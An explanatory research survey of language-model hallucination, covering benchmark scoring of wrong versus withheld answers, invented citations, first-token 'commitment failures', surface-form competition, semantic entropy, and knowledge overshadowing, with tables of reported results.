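Researchers test the newest and largest models on benchmarks that report wrong and withheld answers separately. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that allows "I don't know" as a reply. According to IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes. Ranking models by correct answers alone rewards such guessing.

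Anthropic also sorts answers into correct, wrong and unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the safety report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, the company's internal set of difficult questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. When it did not give the correct answer, it was therefore about twice as likely to give a wrong one as to express doubt. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right.

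The most recent public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a set of questions from business, law, health, software and other fields, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

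The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the wrong share can be calculated from the net score and the accuracy. Fable got 68% correct and had a net score of 46, which implies that 22% were wrong and the remaining 10% were withheld or partial answers. The table uses the same arithmetic for two earlier results from Artificial Analysis, on the assumption that partial answers don't affect the net score.

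| Model and date of the results | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The rows from April and September use an earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences between scores on the two versions mean little. Developers could train models on the questions that are public, but there is no sign that this distorts the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average.

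Gemini's row takes one more step, because its accuracy was not among the three highest and has to come from another measure, the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis defines this as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with its net score of 54, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

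Fable knew the most answers in this test, but by the same formula it gave a wrong answer to about 69% (22 / 32) of the questions it could not answer correctly. GPT-5.5's rate in April was 86%.

This measure is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, though people easily misread it as the share of all answers that are false. A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. To get a rate that low, a model must decline to answer, or only partly answer, nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

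The measure also affects which model looks most reliable. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) presents Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest Artificial Analysis hallucination rate among frontier models, at 4%. Argon was not among the top three on the net score, so it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

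A single hallucination rate published by a developer is even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the rate, initially 4.2%, changed after publication. OpenAI told Fortune that it had corrected the announcement to make the numbers reflect its best estimate of the available model.

None of these results shows how many wrong answers were too specific. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA count the wrong day in the right month as an error, the same as the wrong century. AA-Omniscience does have a category for partial answers, which might include the right year without the day, but its headline figures combine that category with abstentions, so a model would probably gain no more from a true but broader answer than from declining to answer. Measuring over-specific errors would require rescoring the same wrong answers against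 a key with several levels of specificity, like GRANOLA QA's.

### More knowledge or better awareness of its limits

A model can improve its results by knowing more facts or by recognising more reliably which facts it doesn't know. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that most progress on factual questions has come from knowing more facts. They point to results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, where no model combines many correct answers with few errors. Most leading models refuse few questions and make many errors, while those that make fewer errors refuse many questions and give fewer correct answers.

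An earlier pair of Google models fits their account. Gemini 3 Pro answered more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but The Decoder reported that both had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis concluded that the newer model covered more facts but was no more likely to express uncertainty. Anthropic's models were already different when the test appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. It attributed Anthropic's strong position to low hallucination rates, and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy.

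Yona, Geva and Matias suspect that models lack the information to separate their true answers from their false ones. They reviewed studies that tried to do this using a model's confidence, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Their simulated model has an AUROC of 0.71 and had to withhold about half of its correct answers to reach a 5% error rate. At 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. That share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95 or more, which no method they found achieves on questions that depend on knowledge.

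The Gemini 4 results appeared after their paper and are harder to reconcile with this account. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, far below Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. The change in the test cannot explain the difference, because questions that almost every model answers correctly barely affect the rate. Google's newer models clearly withhold more answers. They may also recognise their errors better, but judging that requires knowing how many correct answers they withhold too.

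Suppose Carbon would match Fable's 68% accuracy if it answered every question. Declining to answer some would then have reduced its wrong answers from 32 to 5 per 100 questions, while losing about 9 correct answers, or 14% of those it knew. That is a much better tradeoff than the simulation predicts, and it would mean that Carbon's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones unusually well.

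If Carbon would instead get 80% right, it has given up about a quarter of its correct answers to avoid 15 errors. This is closer to what Yona, Geva and Matias calculate for the best published methods, and a stricter threshold for answering could account for most of the change. Distinguishing between the two possibilities would require a test that sometimes forced the model to answer, whereas AA-Omniscience always lets models decline.

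Even a model with good awareness of its limits may fail to share partial knowledge. Carbon gave no answer or only a partial answer to about 37% of the questions. PaLM 2's results on GRANOLA-EQ suggest that Carbon could have given a broader true answer to some of them, but an abstention contains no answer to check.

### References that do not exist

A short question calls for a single fact, but in a longer reply the model selects which details to include. References are among the most specific details it can give. Each one names authors, a title, a journal and a year, which a reader can check against the real publication.

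The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a hallucination benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany developed. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Web search reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. Newer versions of both models have since been released, so these percentages do not describe the current ones.

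The researchers checked references in two ways. Reference grounding asks whether the cited source exists, and content grounding asks whether it supports the claim. These are the error rates of Claude Opus 4.5 on the research questions:

| Type of error | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source fails the existence check | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

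Search removed most of the false references, presumably because the model could copy real ones from the results. It was less effective against unsupported content. If both rates cover the same claims, at least 22.5% of the claims made with search had a source that passed the existence check but did not support them.

Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a low error rate with search may reflect good retrieval rather than the model's awareness of what it knows. The results for Opus 4.5 are consistent with this. With search, the model had real sources but still went beyond what they contained in a sizeable share of cases.

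A reference to a nonexistent paper can still be partly true. The named authors may work on the subject, and the journal may have published a similar study in the same year. In that case, "a group at this university has studied the question" would have been a correct, less specific answer. Alternatively, the model may have had no relevant knowledge and made up a plausible title, so it had no useful, less specific answer to give. HalluHard's rates do not separate these cases. Separating them would require comparing each false reference with the nearest real publication and recording which parts match.

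Unsupported content is closer to the problem of excess detail, because the model has often found a relevant source. The Decoder reproduces an example from the study in which the model cites the right source for a claim about SimpleQA but invents part of the source's content. Without the invented part, the claim would have been less detailed and true. The published rate also counts claims that the source does not support at all, so it is only an upper limit on how often removing detail would have made a claim true.

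A reply that makes more claims is also more likely to contain an error, even if the model is equally reliable on every claim. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a reply with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. In HalluHard, models that used more reasoning effort wrote longer and more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong. Reasoning reduced hallucination overall, but more of it did not reliably reduce it further, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

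## How a wrong answer wins token by token

A model produces its reply one token at a time, but the reply is graded as a whole. At most positions one token is almost certain, but at a few, several are plausible, and the choice between them can settle the answer. In one reply from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, an early choice determined that the answer would concern Britain, and a later one selected the name "Nicola". The words in between followed almost automatically.

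In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call the position where the answer begins the "commitment step". For wrong answers, they measured how much probability the model had given the right answer at that step.

### Adding up the first tokens of the right answer

One answer can have several names and spellings, so its probability may lie on several tokens. Yeom and colleagues add these together:

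concept mass = sum of P(token) over all first tokens that can begin the right answer

To find the tokens, a program takes the accepted names from the dataset, usually 5 to 20 per question. It writes each name in six ways (as given, in lower case and with a capital letter, each with and without a space in front) and keeps the first token of each version. This typically leaves 12 to 20 different tokens.

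In their main example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

| First token | What it begins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | The right answer | 0.244 |
| C | The right answer | 0.131 |
| St | The right answer | 0.115 |
| Mos | A different answer | 0.312 |

The probabilities of the three right tokens add up to 0.490. (The paper gives the total as 0.501, perhaps because it includes some smaller tokens.) Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it picks "Mos" and gets the answer wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 would start with one of the right tokens about half the time.

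### Results on 3,000 questions

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models and their nine base versions, all from Alibaba's Qwen family or Meta's Llama family. The models had between 0.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model used greedy decoding to answer 3,000 short questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A program compared each reply with the accepted names and counted it as wrong if none matched.

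A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if the concept mass was at least 0.2. Some of these are first-token failures, in which the model's first token, such as "Mos", does not fit the right answer. The table shows six of the nine tuned models.

| Tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First-token failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
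| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

Both percentages are shares of all wrong answers. The number of commitment failures also rose with model size, from 401 to 780 in the Llama models, while other errors fell from 2,158 to 879. The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

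Yeom and colleagues describe their cut-off of 0.2 as conservative but somewhat arbitrary. For the largest tuned Llama model, the share of commitment failures is 54% with a cut-off of 0.1 and 37% with 0.4. The share rises with model size at every cut-off they tried.

Base models fail in this way too. The share in Llama base models rose from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion, and the share for Qwen2.5 72B was 42% in the base version and 41% in the tuned version. Three of the small Qwen base models had shares of 2% or less, but these are hard to interpret because the first token was often a line break rather than part of the answer.

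### How much split spellings matter

The St Basil's example is a new case of a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of one concept divide its probability between them. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't among the options. A wrong option such as "puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

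Their correction asks how much the question raises the probability of each option:

score = P(option after the question) / P(option after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:")

With the correction, a rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" no longer loses just because it is rare. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on easy school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

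*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when splitting an answer's probability across several wordings could change which answer wins. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything not on the list. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would total only 0.45 and still lose. For tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, split wordings could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets.

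Splitting is even less of a problem with free answers, because a model that answers "bathtub" is right. It causes an error only when a wrong token is more probable than every right one, as "Mos" was. To see how often merging the spellings would help, Yeom and colleagues re-examined the first-token failures of their four largest models. They grouped the 50 most probable tokens by spelling and picked the group with the highest total. This corrected 5.7% of the failures in the Llama base model (about 12 of 3,000 questions) and 6.7% in the Qwen base model (about 8), but only 2.4% (about 4) and 1.8% (about 2) in the tuned versions.

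These small gains conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that wrong answers differ from right ones because their probability is spread over alternative wordings. That claim relies on a comparison within Qwen3.5 9B. The probability of the most likely right token averaged 0.26 in first-token failures and 0.78 in correct answers that also had a concept mass of at least 0.2. But an appendix gives the total concept mass of the two groups as about 0.26 and 0.79, so one spelling held nearly all of the right answer's probability in both. The right answer lost mainly because the model gave it less probability in total, and the appendix calls split spellings secondary in the larger tuned models.

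### Stronger rivals in tuned models

Two ratios distinguish failures caused by split spellings from those caused by a strong rival token. The first is the share of the concept mass on the most probable spelling, which is low when several spellings divide the mass. The second is the wrong token's probability divided by the whole concept mass, which is above 1 when the wrong token is more probable than all the right spellings combined. The table gives medians for first-token failures, with the St Basil's example for comparison.

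| Case | Share on the most probable spelling | Wrong token / concept mass |
|---|---|---|
| St Basil's example | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 |

In small models and base models, the right answer's probability is more often split among several spellings, and a wrong token wins narrowly. In large tuned models, one spelling holds almost all of the right answer's probability, but a wrong token is still more probable.

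The wrong token's average probability shows the same change. It rises with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in tuned Llama models, but stays near 0.30 in base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning sharpens the choice of answer, especially in larger models, and that this makes the models confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

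In the largest models, first-token failures did not make up a larger share of wrong answers after tuning. The share was 6.0% in both versions of Qwen2.5 72B, and in Llama 70B it was 11.2% in the base version and 10.2% in the tuned one. However, the margin by which the wrong token won did differ between versions at this size. In smaller Llama models, first-token failures made up a larger share of errors in the tuned version, at 3.3% against about 1.7% with 1 billion parameters and 7.6% against about 3.6% with 3 billion.

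*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) also finds that tuning concentrates probability. It measures this with the branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely ways a text could continue at each step. Tuning typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2.

Such concentration need not come from knowledge. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how models choose among 30 whole numbers, where no choice is more correct than another. Base models spread their probability almost evenly. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share, but the tuned version gave it a probability of 0.9996. In another model, tuning moved the favourite from 17, with a probability of 0.178, to 15, with 0.993. Tuning thus put nearly all the probability on numbers that the base versions gave no reason to expect.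 Testing whether tuning does the same to dates and names would require comparing base and tuned versions on facts that neither has learned.

The best evidence on factual questions concerns calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but the tuned versions were not reliably so.

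The training objective may explain why instruction-tuned models are more overconfident than base models. A base model that puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time could predict its training text better by lowering that 70%. Training on text therefore tends to remove the mismatch, provided the model can tell early on which answer it is likely to give. Instruction tuning has a different objective, with no such correction built in. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also finds that tuned models are overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whichever tuning dataset the developers used.

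In newer models the first token may have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B puts 99.5% of its probability on one opening token, and Qwen3.6 27B puts 97.4%. Yet Gemma was right about equally often whichever of the 20 most probable opening tokens it was forced to start with. These tokens only open a longer response, so to apply the method of Yeom and colleagues, one would first have to find the later position where the answer begins.

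### Whether the model knew the answer

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* claims in its subtitle that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". The evidence for this is weaker than the rate of 16% to 47% suggests, because concept mass counts only first tokens, and different answers can start with the same token.

In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer and the reply went wrong later. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. All the probability on "Adam" counts towards Smith, although all of it might belong to the answer "Adam Levine".

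For some kinds of fact, many of the possible answers start with the same word. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examines a dataset in which 29 of the 69 university names start with "University". A model can predict that word for almost anyone without any information about where the person studied. A proof in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) assumes that the first token settles which person or thing a name refers to, and that the remaining tokens follow almost automatically. That assumption holds for "Mos" followed by "cow", but not for names that start with "Adam" or "University".

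Yeom and colleagues give a formula that makes the problem exact. They imagine that a model first settles on an answer and then on a token to begin it. The gap between concept mass and the probability of settling on the right answer is then limited:

gap ≤ (1 − γ) + (K − 1) × ε

Here γ is the chance that the model begins with one of the listed tokens when it is giving the right answer. K is the number of possible answers, and ε is the highest chance that a wrong answer begins with a listed token. If "Adam Levine" is one of the possible answers, ε is close to 1. The formula then allows any gap, so the concept mass can be 0.9 while Adam Smith has almost no probability.

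The results for Qwen3.5 9B suggest that errors after the first token matter in practice. The model put at least 0.8 of its probability on first tokens of the right answer for 840 questions, but still got 31% of those questions wrong. These errors make up about two fifths of its commitment failures. No rival first token could have had a probability above 0.2, so nearly all of these replies must have started with a token that fit the right answer and gone wrong afterwards.

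In the two largest tuned models, 77% and 83% of the replies that began correctly and then went wrong also had a second token that fitted the correct answer. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver", the agricultural scientist, given instead of "George Washington". The models' uncertainty at the second token was close to zero, which Yeom and colleagues interpret as an early commitment to the whole wrong phrase. But low uncertainty about "Washington" after "George" is not evidence of a commitment to "Carver", because "Washington" fits both names. These replies went wrong at the third token or later, where the researchers did not measure uncertainty.

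The scoring may also have affected this group. A correct reply counts as wrong if its wording is not on the list, and such a reply will often share its first tokens with a listed name. The Carver example is puzzling, because a program that accepts any reply containing "George Washington" would have marked it correct. Yeom and colleagues do not report checking the answers marked wrong by hand, so some of them may have been right.

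Some of the commitment failures may have been over-specific errors. If the right answer is "April 16, 1991" and the model answers "April 20, 1991", both start with the token "April". The reply would count as a commitment failure if "April" had enough probability, even though that token gives only the month. The paper does not break its results down by type of answer, so the number of such cases is unknown.

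First-token failures are better evidence, because the model produced a token that cannot begin the right answer while giving at least 0.2 probability to tokens that can. They make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers in tuned models. Some of the probability on the right openings may still belong to a third answer, as when probability on "Saint" could come from Saint Petersburg.

A probability of 0.2 is also a low threshold for saying that a model knows an answer. In a typical first-token failure of the tuned Qwen 72B, the wrong token had a probability of about 0.57 and the right answer about 0.35. A person who gave two answers those probabilities would not normally claim to know the less likely one.

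*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests knowledge more directly by giving a model the right first token and letting it finish. For Llama 3.1 8B, one token corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. This cue is also a hint, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. The researchers therefore also tried wrong openings of the same kind and similar prior probability. The models continued these less confidently than the right ones, although they rarely found the right opening without help. In many of the corrected errors, the model had also proposed the right opening itself or reached the answer when it reasoned first. Models therefore have usable knowledge of the answer in at least some cases where they get it wrong, but it may be enough only to recognise the answer, not to produce it.

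The results for longer replies conflict, so they do not settle the matter. When Yeom and colleagues had Qwen3.5 9B answer 500 questions in full sentences, they reported an average concept mass of 0.77 at the commitment step of wrong answers. An appendix reports almost no concept mass at any step of wrong answers from the same model under the same instruction. The appendix covers only replies that clearly named a single answer, which may explain part of the difference.

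Yeom and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that when a reply starts correctly and then goes wrong, a concept mass of 0.2 cannot distinguish support for the right answer from support for a wrong phrase that starts the same way. Their measure also needs the answer key, so it cannot detect errors when the model is in use. The experiments cover answers of one to three tokens, greedy decoding and two model families.

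### Errors that repeated sampling misses

A well-known method for detecting errors also adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, then used a language model to group answers that implied each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy is the entropy, or spread, of the probability across these groups, so it is high when the samples disagree in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old.

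Semantic entropy detects answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its samples fall into one group when sorted by meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0, as it is for a right answer that never varies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude consistent errors from the method's scope.

In some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong, according to *Semantic Energy* (2025). In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors weaken detection in four tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Semantic entropy distinguished other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent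 errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

Tan and colleagues also found that, on science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The self-consistent errors were mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. Misconceptions widespread in the training text would presumably produce more overlap.

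Commitment failures differ from self-consistent errors. Yeom and colleagues suggest that sharpening may explain why measures of uncertainty miss confident errors, but a first-token failure leaves at least 0.2 of the probability on other tokens. At temperature 1, the chance that 20 samples all avoid those tokens is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so repeated sampling would almost always reveal the disagreement.

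Lowering the temperature makes a right answer that is already less likely than a wrong one appear even less often in samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong answer has 0.8, temperature 0.5 reduces the right answer's share to about 6%. All 15 samples would then be wrong about 40% of the time. For an error to persist across samples even at temperature 1, the model must give almost no probability to anything else, so it has little concept mass on the right answer.

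### When a broader answer would help

The remedy for divided probability depends on what the model is divided between. If it splits its probability between "Saint" and "St", adding the two together identifies the cathedral, and a broader answer such as "a building in Moscow" would only discard correct detail. If it splits its probability between Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane, at most one can be right, but adding them together supports "Australia", just as adding probabilities up a concept graph supports broader answers about professions. If the split is between Melbourne and Toronto, no useful broader answer covers both, so it is better for the model to say that it is unsure.

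Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Saint Basil's" and "St Basil's", but it treats Melbourne and Sydney as no closer than Melbourne and Toronto, even though the first two are both in Australia. A high value is a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't show whether a broader one, such as "Australia", would be safe.

The method can also misread a difference in detail as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1 October 1998" and others gave "1998". The date implies the year but the year does not imply the date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error, even though every sample had the same year. A method for choosing the level of detail would have to use implication in one direction and count the full date as support for the year.

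Concept mass has the same gap, since it adds up the probabilities of different names for one answer at one level of detail. Yeom and colleagues did not test whether a broader answer held most of the probability when the model gave a specific one.

Competition between tokens also cannot by itself explain why the winning answer is specific. In the birthplace example, Melbourne leads with only 0.30 because the other cities divide the rest. Suppose the model also gave some probability to "Australia" and reduced every city's probability in proportion. "Australia" would win under greedy decoding if its probability were more than 0.23. If tuning had raised Melbourne's share among the cities to 0.57, "Australia" would need more than 0.36.

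A broad answer can therefore win more easily when specific answers split the probability between them, though sharpening makes this harder. If a model is unsure of the city but still names one under greedy decoding, it must assign very little probability to outputting the broad answer, however likely that answer is to be true.

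## When a familiar association displaces the right answer

In the birthplace example, the model divides its probability among several cities. A model can also put most of its probability on a single wrong answer because part of the question strongly suggests it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. He is closely associated with North Korea, but he is a politician.

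### How one part of a question outweighs another

The same group had named this effect a year earlier, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). A common part of a question overshadows a rarer part if

P(answer | common part and rarer part) ≈ P(answer | common part alone)

In the example, "North Korea" overshadows "singer" if deleting "singer" would hardly change the answer.

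Zhang and colleagues first looked for the effect in OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model listed Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The count probably missed many wordings, since the model did name Fei-Fei Li. If the text really had contained nothing about female AI scientists, the errors would have come from missing knowledge rather than overshadowing.

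### Producing the effect with controlled training data

To control what the models had seen, the researchers trained them further on invented facts. In one task, the model learns where events happened. A pair of facts in the 2025 paper places "CBS decided to revive the Million Second Quiz" in New York City and "HBO acquired the rights to The Loner" in Barcelona. Both come with the question "Where did this event happen?", but the training set contains many more events with the first answer than with the second. The researchers then ask about the rarer events and count how often the model gives the common answer:

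relative error rate = P("New York City" for a Barcelona event) / P("New York City" for a New York event)

The division corrects for how well the model learned the common facts. If the model answers "New York City" for 90% of the New York events and 45% of the Barcelona events, the relative error rate is 45% divided by 90%, or 50%. The table shows the 2024 results for events and places at four ratios of common to rare facts.

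| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 32.6% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every model. It also rose in tasks about the time of an event or a person's gender, and in questions containing "not", which had some of the highest rates, at 72.7% to 83.0% for Llama 2 7B.

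False statements in the training data cannot explain these errors, because the answer key treated every invented fact as true. But the models may never have learned some of the rarer facts, and the relative error rate does not correct for that.

A decoding method in the 2025 paper gives some evidence that the models had learned more than their answers showed. It compares the model's probabilities for the full question with those for the question without its rarer part:

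score = log P(token | full question) − log P(token | question without the rarer part)

Tokens that the common part alone would produce lose their advantage. On questions about when events happened, this raised exactly correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0% for a chat version of Llama 2 7B, without further training. In those extra cases, the rarer part had made the right answer more probable, but not enough for greedy decoding to select it.

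### The law relating errors to popularity, length and size

For more precise control, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of common facts divided by the number of rare ones. It ran from 2 to 100.
- L, relative length, is the length of the shared text plus the rarer part, divided by the length of the rarer part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the shared text has six words and "singer" is one, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.
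- S is the number of parameters in the model.

The relative error rate R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α × log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β × log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ × log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set how steeply the rate rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the fitted rate is zero. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the rate.

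The table above allows a rough check. Llama 2's rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1. With the ratio on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those two results predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the actual 59.4% and 67.8%. For GPT-J, the same calculation gives 47.6% and 61.8%, which are 7 and 9 points too high. Zhang and colleagues also used the law from the random sequences to predict the error rates of models trained on invented facts, and their predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average.

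The law can hold only over a limited range. At a ratio of 10,000:1, Llama's line would reach 121%, which would mean that the model gave the common answer more often for rare events than for common ones.

The evidence on model size is less clear than the evidence on popularity. The 2024 paper reports results for five sizes of Pythia trained on random sequences, and the average rate rose only from 77% at 160 million parameters to 82% at 2.8 billion. At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% against 92.7%. The other comparisons mix model families, which differ in more than size.

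The 2025 paper also gives an example of the effect of prompt length in a larger model, GPT-4o. When asked how likely a dead cat is to be alive after someone puts it in Schrödinger's box and then opens the box, GPT-4o answered 0%. When the prompt described the thought experiment at greater length but still said the cat was dead, it answered 50%, the standard answer for a cat that starts out alive. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows how a familiar setting can outweigh one decisive word.

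Zhang and colleagues explain the law as a result of generalisation, in which a model that learns a common pattern well also applies it where it does not hold. They support this with a mathematical bound on how well a model generalises, which tightens as common facts become more numerous and the shared text longer. But the bound covers only errors on the common facts. Their claim that learning these facts better causes more errors on the rare ones is an interpretation that the proof does not establish.

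### Separating a wrong association from missing knowledge

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents TrapQA, a set of tests built to separate the two. The main part has 2,925 questions, each requiring a model to choose between two scientists with closely matching Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, followed by one fact that rules out one of them.

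One question asks whether a description fits Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. The description mentions theoretical physics, a named lectureship, membership of the Royal Society and never having received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the researchers ask whether each man received it. A model that answers both questions correctly but still chooses Einstein apparently had the facts and did not apply them.

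The researchers also repeated the main questions with both profiles in the prompt, so the model no longer had to remember anything. No model had web search.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors where the model got both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
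| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
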